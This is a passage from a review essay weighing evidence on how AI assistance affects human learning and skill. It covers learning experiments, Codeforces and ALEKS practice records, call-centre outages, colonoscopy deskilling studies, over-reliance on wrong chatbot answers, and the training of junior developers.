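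The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on work and education, reports results for 133 lawyers at 11 firms. The work of lawyers using an AI tool was 0.34 SD higher in quality after ten days and 0.38 SD higher after 90, with junior lawyers gaining the most. When everyone worked without the tool, the AI group was still 0.32 SD ahead, but most of this gain came from senior lawyers, who were 0.45 SD ahead. Among juniors, both good and poor results became more common. The AI group also received training that the others didn't, which could have produced some of the gain.

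| Study | Task | Time allowed | Form of help | Test without AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | School maths | Practice period | Plain GPT-4 | After practice | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | School maths | Practice period | GPT-4 with hints | After practice | No detectable change |
| Contractor and Reyes | New topic and essay | Up to 35 min, mostly used in full | Ordinary ChatGPT | At once; after a week | +0.28 SD; +0.21 SD |
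| Liu and colleagues | Fractions (two experiments) | Own pace, about 15 min | GPT-5 with answers ready | At once | −0.45 SD; −0.20 SD |
| Wu and colleagues | Logic puzzles | 20 min | One position per request, at a price | Same session | Slightly less improvement, possibly chance |
| Chen and colleagues | Proofs | Homework, own pace | Hints and feedback | Next midterm | No significant difference |
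| Autor and colleagues | Patent drafting | Three months of work | Drafting tool and training | After three months | +0.32 SD, mostly among seniors |

### Who does the thinking

The most common explanation for these differences is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves rather than leaving it to the AI. The contrast between the Middlebury students and the people solving fractions fits this explanation. At Middlebury, 61 per cent of those who used ChatGPT used it only as a tutor, while in the second fraction experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group mainly used the AI to get answers.

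Some evidence for this explanation comes from six randomised experiments, including Bastani's, that Contractor and Reyes found. In each, everyone used the same AI, but researchers randomly chose some people to steer towards doing more of the thinking, for example with hints, written advice or compulsory note-taking. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD, but not in the other two. Students in Munich learned no more from the hint-giving tutor than from ChatGPT. In an experiment at the University of Nottingham, written advice made students paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't raise their exam scores.

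The six experiments show that steering people often helps, but not that it helps because people think more, since steering people doesn't control what they do.

An experiment in Berlin by Fischer and colleagues (2025), which Contractor and Reyes review, fits the simplest version of this explanation less well. University students read two passages from an economics textbook and then took an exam alone. Those who could ask an AI tutor questions throughout the reading scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Those who could use the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could have been chance. If learning depended mainly on how long people struggled alone, the delay should have helped. A tutor's answer may be more useful at the moment someone gets confused.

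### Whether study time is fixed

AI can also reduce learning by letting people finish sooner. In the fraction experiments, people received a fixed payment and could leave as soon as they were done, so they had a reason to take the AI's answers. At Middlebury, by contrast, students who finished early had to wait for the session to end. Both groups there spent about 33 minutes on the topic, and the AI group spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching, as Contractor and Reyes's model predicts.

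Two other studies fit this explanation. In Bergh and Vassar's programming experiment, ChatGPT users spent eight minutes less on the problems and remembered less. Strömberg and colleagues (2026), whom Contractor and Reyes cite, found that among Chinese secondary students who used AI, the exam loss was concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well. But the students set their own pace, and the slower ones may also have been more conscientious.

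Fixing the study time doesn't guarantee that AI help will lead to a gain. In the logic puzzle experiment, everyone had 20 minutes, and the AI's help didn't improve later performance. The AI only revealed answers, so people couldn't use the time they saved to get an explanation. The Nottingham students had about 20 minutes to practise Esperanto, and those with ChatGPT attempted fewer questions and learned no more than those without it. They could have asked ChatGPT for explanations, but may not have.

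None of these experiments randomised whether people could stop early. Researchers could test the effect by giving everyone AI, then letting a random half leave when they finish and asking the rest to keep studying until the time is up. For now, the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differ in many other ways. Students outside a laboratory can use AI to save time, so Contractor and Reyes don't conclude from their result that AI will raise learning in general.

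### What people already know

The results for patent lawyers suggest that people need some expertise to learn from AI. A senior lawyer can see why a patent claim drafted by the tool is too narrow and remember the better wording. A junior lawyer may accept the claim, or correct it without understanding what was wrong. AI would then improve both lawyers' drafts, but mainly the senior lawyer would learn from using it. The same could be true of programmers who review an agent's code.

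Knowing the subject is neither necessary for a gain nor enough to prevent a loss. The Middlebury students knew almost nothing about their topics, answering only 30 per cent of the questions correctly before they began, but they still learned more with AI. They were strong students, though, so they may have known how to study an unfamiliar subject and what to ask. The participants in the fraction experiments already knew basic fractions, but did worse after using AI.

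The comparison between senior and junior lawyers is also less reliable than the overall result. Researchers can't assign seniority the way they can assign AI use, and senior lawyers may differ in the work they do as well as in what they know. The groups are also small, since if two-thirds of the lawyers had the tool, as planned, and half were senior, the figure for seniors comes from about 44 people with AI and 22 without.

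Researchers could test more directly whether prior knowledge matters by randomising when beginners get the AI. Half could learn the basics first, and the other half could use AI from the start. If it does matter, the first group should learn more from the same amount of time with the AI.

### What the test measures

The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts, and reading a good explanation can directly help someone answer questions about these. Fractions and proofs require people to carry out a method, which they learn largely by practising it. The type of test might therefore explain why AI raised scores at Middlebury but not in the maths experiments.

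Several results don't fit this explanation. The Middlebury students wrote an essay and answered questions, and their gains a week later were similar on both. The patent lawyers had to produce drafts, and they improved. In a trial in Sierra Leone by Google's LearnLM team (2026), teachers used Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, and pupils scored 0.26 SD higher on a test taken without it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers took a quiz that didn't require them to write code, but those who had worked with AI scored lower.

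No experiment in the table randomised the type of test, but researchers don't need to, because they can give every participant several types. If the same people gained on questions about concepts and lost on exercises, that would be much better evidence that the type of test matters than a comparison between studies with different subjects, tools and participants.

The timing of the test may matter as much as its content. Liu and colleagues tested people seconds after they lost access to the AI. Some of the loss in performance may have come from annoyance, which would soon pass, and some from a lack of practice, which would last longer. The study can't separate the two because it didn't test anyone again later.

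Random assignment directly supports only one of the four explanations, the one about who does the thinking, and it tested only what people were steered to do. That explanation fits the results better in a narrower form, that AI lowers scores when it takes over the activity people will later have to do alone. People who copied answers to fraction problems missed practice in solving them. Most Middlebury students who used ChatGPT had it explain the topic, and then had to show that they understood it. The patent lawyers are the main exception. The tool helped them draft, yet their drafting without it still improved, perhaps because the senior lawyers could learn from its drafts.

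This narrower explanation was fitted to existing results, so it needs testing on new ones. If it holds for programming, someone who discusses a design with an agent and lets the agent write the code should get better at explaining designs but still struggle to write or debug code alone.

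## Practice records followed over years

Most of the experiments so far ended within a day or a few months, but people take years to become good programmers. A small loss in one session might add up over hundreds of sessions, or it might disappear as people catch up. Records from websites where people practise can help show which happens. They also show what people do when no researcher has told them which tool to use or when to stop.

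But heavy AI users may have differed from other learners before they used AI, as in other studies without random assignment, and much else changes over the same years, including the job market. Most practice sites also can't detect a chat assistant open in another window, so researchers have to infer AI use from the traces it might leave and consider other explanations for those traces.

### Inferring AI use on Codeforces

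*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. People use the site to practise solving programming problems and to compete in timed contests, and their contest results determine their ratings, much as in chess. Nobody supervises the contests. Codeforces banned AI from them in September 2024 but doesn't enforce the ban.

Of these users, 2,480 had also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Both contests ban AI and normally take place in person under supervision. Their qualifying rounds also ban AI, though Yao doesn't know how strictly organisers supervise the early ones.

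To infer how people practised, Yao used three measures from their practice submissions:

- the share of problems they solved on the first attempt
- the typical number of attempts per solved problem
- how often they tried again within 30 minutes of a failed submission

Someone who writes a solution by hand might fail one of the site's tests, find the bug and resubmit five minutes later. Solutions pasted in from an AI are more likely to pass at once, but when one fails, the user may be unable to fix code they didn't write. AI use should therefore raise first-attempt success and reduce both the number of attempts and the number of quick retries. Yao combined these three measures into one score, the "AI-prompt signature".

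This pattern is only indirect evidence of AI use. Programmers who test everything before submitting, or who pick easy problems, produce it too. Someone who asks an AI for a hint and then debugs by hand may not produce it.

Yao checked whether the signature simply reflects skill, and it doesn't seem to. Before ChatGPT, higher-rated users succeeded slightly less often on the first attempt, probably because they chose harder problems.

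It is less clear that the signature reflects AI. After ChatGPT's release, first-attempt success rose about six percentage points more among users who entered their first rated contest after Copilot's launch in June 2021 than among those who entered theirs by 2018. But practice was already changing before the AI tools appeared. At the same career stage, users who started after Copilot's launch did not differ in first-attempt success from those who started between 2019 and the launch. The gap between the newest and oldest users was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest, which AI was most likely to solve. Established users moved slightly away from the signature when ChatGPT came out. Yao still considers AI the leading explanation but says the data can't verify it, so "AI-style practice" is a safer name than "AI use".

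### Slower gains among ordinary users

Yao then compared average ratings before and after ChatGPT's release for 6,690 users who had kept practising, adjusting for their earlier ratings. Among those who had not reached the AI-free finals, a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or about 6 per cent of the average 300-point gain. These users were still improving, but more slowly, unlike the endoscopists who became worse at finding growths without AI after their clinics introduced it.

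Among finalists, the gain was only about 4 points smaller per SD, with a plausible range of 16 points smaller to 9 points larger. The lack of a significant link is therefore not good evidence that there was no link. The difference between finalists and ordinary users was barely significant (p = 0.048).

The pattern was clearer when Yao separated users by when they had started competing. Converted to rating points per SD of the signature, the results were:

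| First rated contest | Ordinary users | Finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −6 | −4 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −16 | 0 |
| After Copilot's launch, to 2024 | −34 | +20 |

Among ordinary users, the link was strongest for those who had learned with AI available, as one would expect if AI caused it. None of the figures for finalists is statistically significant, and the +20 comes from only 260 people.

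The contrast with finalists also depends on who stayed active. After ChatGPT's release, 43 per cent of finalists practised too little to be included in the analysis, compared with 34 per cent of ordinary users. When Yao included people who had practised only occasionally, a stronger signature was associated with significantly smaller gains among finalists too.

Another result makes it doubtful that AI-style practice slowed anyone down. Yao also looked at 4,480 users who had practised enough in both periods to show whether their habits had changed. Ordinary users whose practice had moved towards the signature gained no less than those whose practice hadn't. The 18-point difference may therefore come from the kind of people who practise this way rather than from the practice itself. Yao's theory makes no prediction here, because some users who move towards the signature may be learning more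 and others less.

People can use AI in Codeforces contests, so ratings don't purely measure unaided performance. Ratings are also relative, so if everyone improved equally, nobody's rating would rise. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) show in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* that chess ratings can hide changes for this reason. After the pandemic, games between players with given ratings ended the way games between higher-rated players had before it, especially at lower levels, although players' ranks showed no unusual reshuffling. Likewise, in Yao's data, programmers with AI-style practice could fall behind others in rating even if both groups learned more than earlier programmers did.

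### Team scores at the ICPC finals

The ICPC finals provide a cleaner test, because contestants can't use AI there. Yao measured how far 444 contestants had moved towards the signature since the year before ChatGPT's release. Among the 67 who had started competing after Copilot's launch, those who had moved further tended to be on teams that solved more problems (p = 0.055).

The link is small and uncertain. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8 for these contestants' teams. Each score is also for a team of three, so it may reflect the teammates' skill rather than the contestant's. The link was more positive than among contestants who had started by 2018 (p = 0.028), but a more cautious calculation raised that p-value to 0.18. At the olympiad, where contestants compete individually, the result was in the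 same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

### Selection or better training

Yao explains both findings by selection. Some people delegate their practice to AI, while others use AI but still do the work, and both groups can show the same signature. Codeforces includes both groups, but people who have delegated their practice are unlikely to pass qualifying rounds without AI. The finalists with strong signatures are therefore mostly people who kept doing the work, and AI may have made their practice more productive.

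In Yao's model, skill *z* depends on a person's effort *e* and their use of AI *a*:

z = L(e, a), where L(0, a) = 0

More AI increases what a person learns from each unit of effort, but someone who makes no effort gains no skill, however good the AI. For example, if the skill gained (L) were e × (1 + a), 10 units of effort (e) with *a* at 0.3 would produce 13 units of skill instead of 10. This relationship fits the evidence on delegation, but it rules out learning from a solution the AI wrote, unless reading it closely counts as effort.

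Contests without AI could produce this pattern by filtering out some people or by changing how people practise, since someone who expects a test without AI has a reason to learn. Yao can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Training could also explain the weak link between signature and rating among finalists, even if the ban on AI had no effect. Many finalists practise with coaches, teammates and carefully chosen problems, so their progress may depend less on how they behave on Codeforces. A coach would also notice if someone couldn't explain their own solution. Yao acknowledges that training would have this effect and that the data can't separate it from selection.

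General ability is a less convincing alternative explanation. Among people who started after Copilot's launch and had similar earlier ratings, those with a strong signature still tended to gain less, but only if they had not reached the finals. To separate the effects of selection and training, researchers could look for a contest that added or dropped supervised qualifying rounds while teams kept the same coaches.

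Even if Yao's account is right, it shows only that AI-style practice is compatible with a high level of skill. The finalists were unusual to begin with, so an ordinary user might not improve by practising as they do.

### Less time on problems that AI can solve

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, a mathematics platform that chooses topics according to what students seem to know. The courses ranged from fifth grade in American schools to college algebra. These records allowed a better comparison because the same course included some problems that students could easily give to an AI and others that they couldn't.

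Word problems, such as one about mixing two solutions, consist entirely of text that a student can paste into a chatbot. Graph problems require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had become quicker in general, or the platform had changed, both kinds of problem should take less time, whereas pasting questions into ChatGPT should mainly reduce the time spent on word problems.

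After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by about 2.8 per cent per quarter relative to graph problems. The researchers measured time on a logarithmic scale, where the quarterly change was −0.0284, so the total over 11 quarters was:

e^(−0.0284 × 11) − 1 ≈ −27 per cent

The fall was 31 per cent for high-school students and 9 per cent for middle-school students. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change, perhaps because they work under closer supervision. Before ChatGPT, the older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the true effect may be larger.

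Less study time isn't necessarily bad, since students could have learned to solve word problems faster. To check, the researchers examined 12.2 million response times from a test that colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Relative time on word problems fell by about 12 per cent when the test was unsupervised but didn't change when it was supervised. Students therefore seem to have been faster only where they could use AI.

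### What students retained

The placement test also showed what students could do alone. The system chooses most of the questions based on a student's earlier answers, so the researchers used only one question per session that it had chosen independently of those answers. This left 6,698 supervised answers from 2020 to 2025.

By the end of that period, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem in supervised tests had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 60 per cent of students used to get a question right, this fall would reduce that to about 53 per cent. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

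Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could easily explain the opposite results in supervised and unsupervised tests. They are probably right about the unsupervised tests, where students could look up the answers. But the fall in supervised tests could have a separate cause. If students' reading had worsened, for example, they would do worse on word problems alone, while those without supervision could hide this by using AI. The researchers found no such decline before ChatGPT, but the retention records covered only about ten quarters of that period.

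The researchers also couldn't follow individual students from practice to test. The study times came from students in ALEKS courses, and the retention scores came from different students who took the placement test. Nobody recorded AI use in either group. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Still, the two findings together fit the short experiments in which people copied answers and then did worse alone. Copying may do extra harm on a platform like ALEKS, which treats a correct answer as a sign of knowledge and so may move a student on from a topic they still need to practise.

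Programming exercises are more like the word problems than the graphs, because students can paste both the instructions and the answer as text. Graphs may soon stop being a useful comparison, since newer AI can read images and operate a browser.

### Call-centre workers during outages

People can also get better at a task while an AI suggests what to do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Workers using the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and the least experienced benefited most.

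The assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, which let the researchers see how people worked without it. During these outages, workers who had used it for only a month were hardly faster at finishing chats than before they got it, but after three months of use they were noticeably faster. They therefore seem to have learned something rather than only followed instructions.

The workers who had followed the suggestions most closely in their first month learned the most. Those who had often ignored them were no faster during outages. This seems to conflict with the finding that people learn little from copying, but a worker who sends a suggested reply sees at once how the customer reacts, and soon has another customer with a similar problem. The reply is also short enough to remember, unlike most of what a coding agent writes.

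The evidence has gaps. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, and workers chose how closely to follow the assistant. The researchers could measure the length of individual chats but not whether each one solved the customer's problem, so some workers may have become quicker without becoming better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a later experiment at Alibaba, also reports shorter chats with AI, but it doesn't fill these gaps and leaves AI's long-term effect on workers' skills to future research.

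The result suggests that following an AI's suggestions can build skill when the suggestions are small, the situation recurs, and people can see whether each one worked. A programmer might learn the commands for saving and sharing code this way, because they need the same few every day. Database design would be harder to learn this way, since a bad design may cause no trouble for months.

### Chess players who trained with computers

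Chess players had machines to practise with decades before programmers did. Gaessler and Piezunka explain in *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance* that chess computers became widely available in Western countries from 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until the late 1980s. In *Training with AI* (2023), they used this difference to estimate the computers' effect on more than 20,000 players in half a million tournament games.

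Players with access to the computers improved faster. Yao estimates the gain at about 11 rating points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. The computers helped most where human partners were scarce, and they helped only if they played better than the person using them. Western and Soviet players differed in other ways too, but the tournaments measured what people could do without a computer.

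Players who practised against a computer still had to choose every move themselves, and they lost if they chose badly. A coding agent usually writes the code that the learner would otherwise have written. A closer equivalent to the computer opponent would be an AI that sets programmers problems or tries to break into their app, but leaves them to write the code.

However, people who trained with chess computers were worse at noticing and exploiting human mistakes, because the computers made different ones. Programmers who practise only with AI may similarly learn to handle its typical errors but struggle with their colleagues' errors.

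## Loss of existing skills and over-reliance on AI

The Codeforces users and chess players were still improving, though at different speeds. People who already have a skill risk getting worse at it once an AI does part of the work. The most discussed evidence comes from medicine, where clinics routinely record how well doctors perform.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months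 after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the clinics had AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Older patients and men have more adenomas, but adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

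Still, anything else that changed around the start of 2022 could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme that January, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, a professor of clinical AI suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. That is uncertain, because they were also doing fewer screening examinations. The patients may well have differed too, in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they found.

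The results for procedures with AI also count against lost skill as the full explanation. When using AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. The difference could be due to chance, but a change in patients or working conditions would explain why detection fell both with and without AI. In procedures without AI, the detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women among the doctors, and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent for the 14 men. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the total fall, and they may have had an unusually good three months beforehand. In their reply to published letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating.

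A later trial in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
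|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, they were no better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after AI was removed, with a plausible range from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. In the Polish study, the odds had fallen by about 30 per cent. The Norwegian trial makes a loss of that size unlikely, but a small loss remains possible. However, AI hadn't helped these experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

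Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may search less carefully without it, so the decline might be temporary. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese centre that had AI in only half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI didn't fall there, although three years of further practice could have hidden a loss. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53, far more than in Poland or Norway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

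Even if AI did cause the Polish decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In the reading experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who had just lost the AI answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the others. Adults don't lose their reading skills within a few minutes, so the first group had probably stopped trying as hard.

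*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that pilots who fly with automation have largely kept their manual skills but have become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

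### Little measured decay among programmers

There is hardly any measured evidence that programmers lose skills by working with AI. Lenharo's article reports the claim that AI degrades software engineers' abilities, but bases it on Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which could not measure loss of existing knowledge because the participants were new to the library. Margondai and colleagues find only industry data on code and programmers' self-reports. Because of this lack of evidence, Maier and colleagues call for long-term studies of experienced developers. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) did follow professional engineers over time, but asked how they experienced their work instead of testing what they could do without AI. The engineers reported a modest shift towards checking code.

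The closest thing to a test of whether developers lose skills by relying on AI is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the output of 36,000 GitHub users. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), experienced developers were about as productive as before, apart from slight delays on simple tasks such as debugging, and less experienced developers produced more and better code during the ban. This is reassuring about 2023, but a similar ban now would be a much harder test. ChatGPT was then less than five months old and couldn't edit anyone's files, so few people could have got out of practice.

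Developers' own accounts are more worrying. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), an engineer with more than ten years of experience who works at a large technology company, writes that he pastes much of his work into an agent, including colleagues' questions. When he took a coding test in which he had to build a tree, a basic way of organising data, in Java, he could have explained the solution but couldn't write it, and he gave up. He concludes that his knowledge of design had survived but his "muscles of execution had withered". In the online discussions analysed in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), developers also describe a collective loss of skill.

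These accounts are sincere, but people who feel they have lost a skill have more reason to write about it than people who notice no change. Malouf has no earlier test score for comparison, and many programmers had to revise for coding tests long before AI. He might also recover the skill with a week of practice, as people often do with a foreign language. He describes the opposite of what happened to the pilots, who kept their manual skill but lost some of their judgment. If programmers' judgment also declined, they would find that harder to notice than a failed coding test.

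A better study would test professional programmers every few months on similar tasks without AI, and have a randomly chosen half of them do some of their ordinary work without it too. If the other half's skills declined more, lack of practice would be the likely cause.

### Accepting wrong answers

People can over-rely on AI without having lost any skill. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning "cognitive surrender". They tested it with puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

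*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, which had 359 participants in a laboratory and 81 online. Some worked on seven puzzles alone. Others could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. People without the chatbot got about 46 per cent right. Those with it got 71 per cent right when it was correct and 31 per cent when it was wrong.

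Participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, and they opened it for more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers more than 90 per cent of the time and its wrong ones about 80 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because people also got more than half of their answers wrong without AI. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 31 per cent is a better measure. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

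Whether people would have been better off without the chatbot depends on how often it was right. If *p* is the share of correct answers, having the chatbot makes no difference on average when:

71*p* + 31(1 − *p*) = 46

This gives *p* = 0.375. Participants would therefore gain on average from any chatbot that was right more than about 38 per cent of the time, even though they used it carelessly. With one that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would get 69 per cent of the puzzles right. The calculation assumes that people would use a more reliable chatbot in the same way, although they might check it even less, and that all mistakes are equally bad. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI can be sensible when it is more accurate than people.

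Their third experiment, with 450 people, paid half of the participants 20 cents for a correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent. The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it can't show which one mattered. Programmers often get quick feedback when code crashes or fails a test. This may protect them from some bad code, but not when an agent leaves customers' data unprotected.

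People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking or did better on reasoning tests were less likely to. Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. Yao cites an experiment in which both experienced radiologists and novice physicians made more wrong diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. He also describes consultants who were 19 per cent less likely to solve a problem beyond GPT-4's abilities when they used it. In another study, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving, so over-reliance may also stop experienced people from learning.

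None of these people were writing code. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, programmers knew they were looking for errors and still missed more in AI-assisted code than in their own. Someone who expects an agent's code to be correct would probably miss even more.

### Training the next experts

A profession can lose skills without any of its members forgetting them, if experts retire before enough beginners have learned to replace them. Yao cites Matthew Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery as a precedent. With the robot, the expert surgeon controlled the procedure from a console, so trainees had less to do. The operations could still go well, but the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees worked out their own.

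The economic argument about programming is that agents make it more expensive for companies to train juniors. Suppose a junior costs a company 60,000 dollars a year and does routine work worth 40,000. The company loses 20,000 a year, which may be worthwhile if the junior later becomes a good senior developer. If an agent can do the same work for 5,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the company, and the annual loss rises to 55,000. The junior may also leave for a competitor once trained. Each company therefore has a reason to let others do the training, even though all of them will need seniors later.

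The argument is weaker if AI also makes juniors useful sooner, because a junior who can do more demanding work with an agent in the first year might cost the company less than before. It would then matter whether that junior was learning or only passing on the agent's work. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites research by Feng, Yun and Wang in which junior developers alternated between over-reliance on AI and cautious avoidance of it. Company policy had more influence than the developers' own preferences on how much control they had over the work. So hiring juniors isn't enough to produce seniors if the company rewards the juniors only for speed.

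The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, according to a Stanford study reported in *Vibe Coding*. The study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used US payroll records up to September 2025. *Vibe Coding* also mentions Momentum Learning, a coding school that closed in April 2024. Its co-founder blamed the closure on AI's effect on entry-level jobs.

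The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because other things changed then too. The US central bank raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made it more expensive for technology companies to grow. Many had hired heavily during the pandemic and were now cutting staff. From 2022, US companies also had to spread their tax deductions for software development over several years. Early ChatGPT could hardly have replaced many junior developers within weeks, so the first part of the fall probably had other causes.

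Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate AI from such causes by adjusting for changes that affected a whole company. Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still showed a relative decline of 16 per cent. This makes AI a more plausible cause, since a general hiring freeze would affect other jobs in the same company too. But the adjustment can't remove causes that affect some jobs more than others. For example, a company short of money might cut new software projects first, and would then need fewer junior developers even without AI. The 16 per cent also covers many occupations, so it isn't an estimate of AI's effect on programmers. The records ended more than a year ago, before agents improved in November 2025, so the effect may have grown since.

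*Vibe Coding* warns that organisations that stop hiring juniors today will have no seniors in five to ten years. The payroll figures show a smaller change, with about four-fifths of the jobs remaining, and today's mid-career developers will be working for decades. A shortage is still possible if the decline continues, and companies would notice it late.

### Whether lost skills matter

People can lose some skills without much harm. Few programmers can write machine code, because compilers produce it from readable code. A study that Margondai and colleagues cite found that frequent users of satellite navigation tend to have worse spatial memory. Many of them would still rather have the navigation. The argument that losing skills to AI is similar depends on AI staying available, doing the old task well, and freeing people to learn something more useful.

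Calculators are the usual comparison for AI. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. In the later one, by Ellington (2003), the clear gains came when students could also use calculators on the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, though calculators did no harm. This evidence is therefore partly about how well students perform with a calculator. Calculators also leave students to decide what to calculate, whereas an agent can plan the whole solution.

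In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who search less for adenomas could pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. But the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors got better at anything else. Software employers do seem to want different skills now. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites a survey of South Korean experts, which found that creative problem-solving, the ability to use AI and an understanding of the business area had displaced technical coding skills as employers' main criteria.

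Compilers are a poor comparison in one important respect, because a programming language has exact rules that leave the compiler little to guess about what the program should do. An instruction in English leaves much more open. If someone asks for an app in which customers can share photos, the agent has to decide who may see them, and it could write flawless code for the wrong choice. Someone still has to notice that there was a choice, however reliable agents become at writing code. A better agent could ask about it, but the person would have to understand the question.

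Directing an agent well therefore takes some knowledge of software. *Agentic Skill Decay* (Osmani, 2026) argues that it takes enough expertise to define a good outcome and enough judgment to choose the right constraints and tests. Osmani, a developer who works with agents, says he acquired his judgment through thousands of small experiences, such as debugging failures and living with designs that had looked good at first. Malouf still had his knowledge of design after he stopped writing code, so an experienced developer may be able to direct agents for years without such practice. It is less clear how a beginner would get that knowledge.

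The need to catch errors depends much more on reliability. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes and gets ten wrong, and a skilled reviewer catches half of them, leaving five. If a better agent gets only two wrong and the reviewer, now out of practice, catches neither, two remain. The software has fewer errors even though the reviewer has become less skilled. But if the better agent makes 1,000 changes in the same time at the same error rate, 20 errors get through. The harm also depends on which errors remain, because one exposed database can do more harm than a hundred misaligned buttons.

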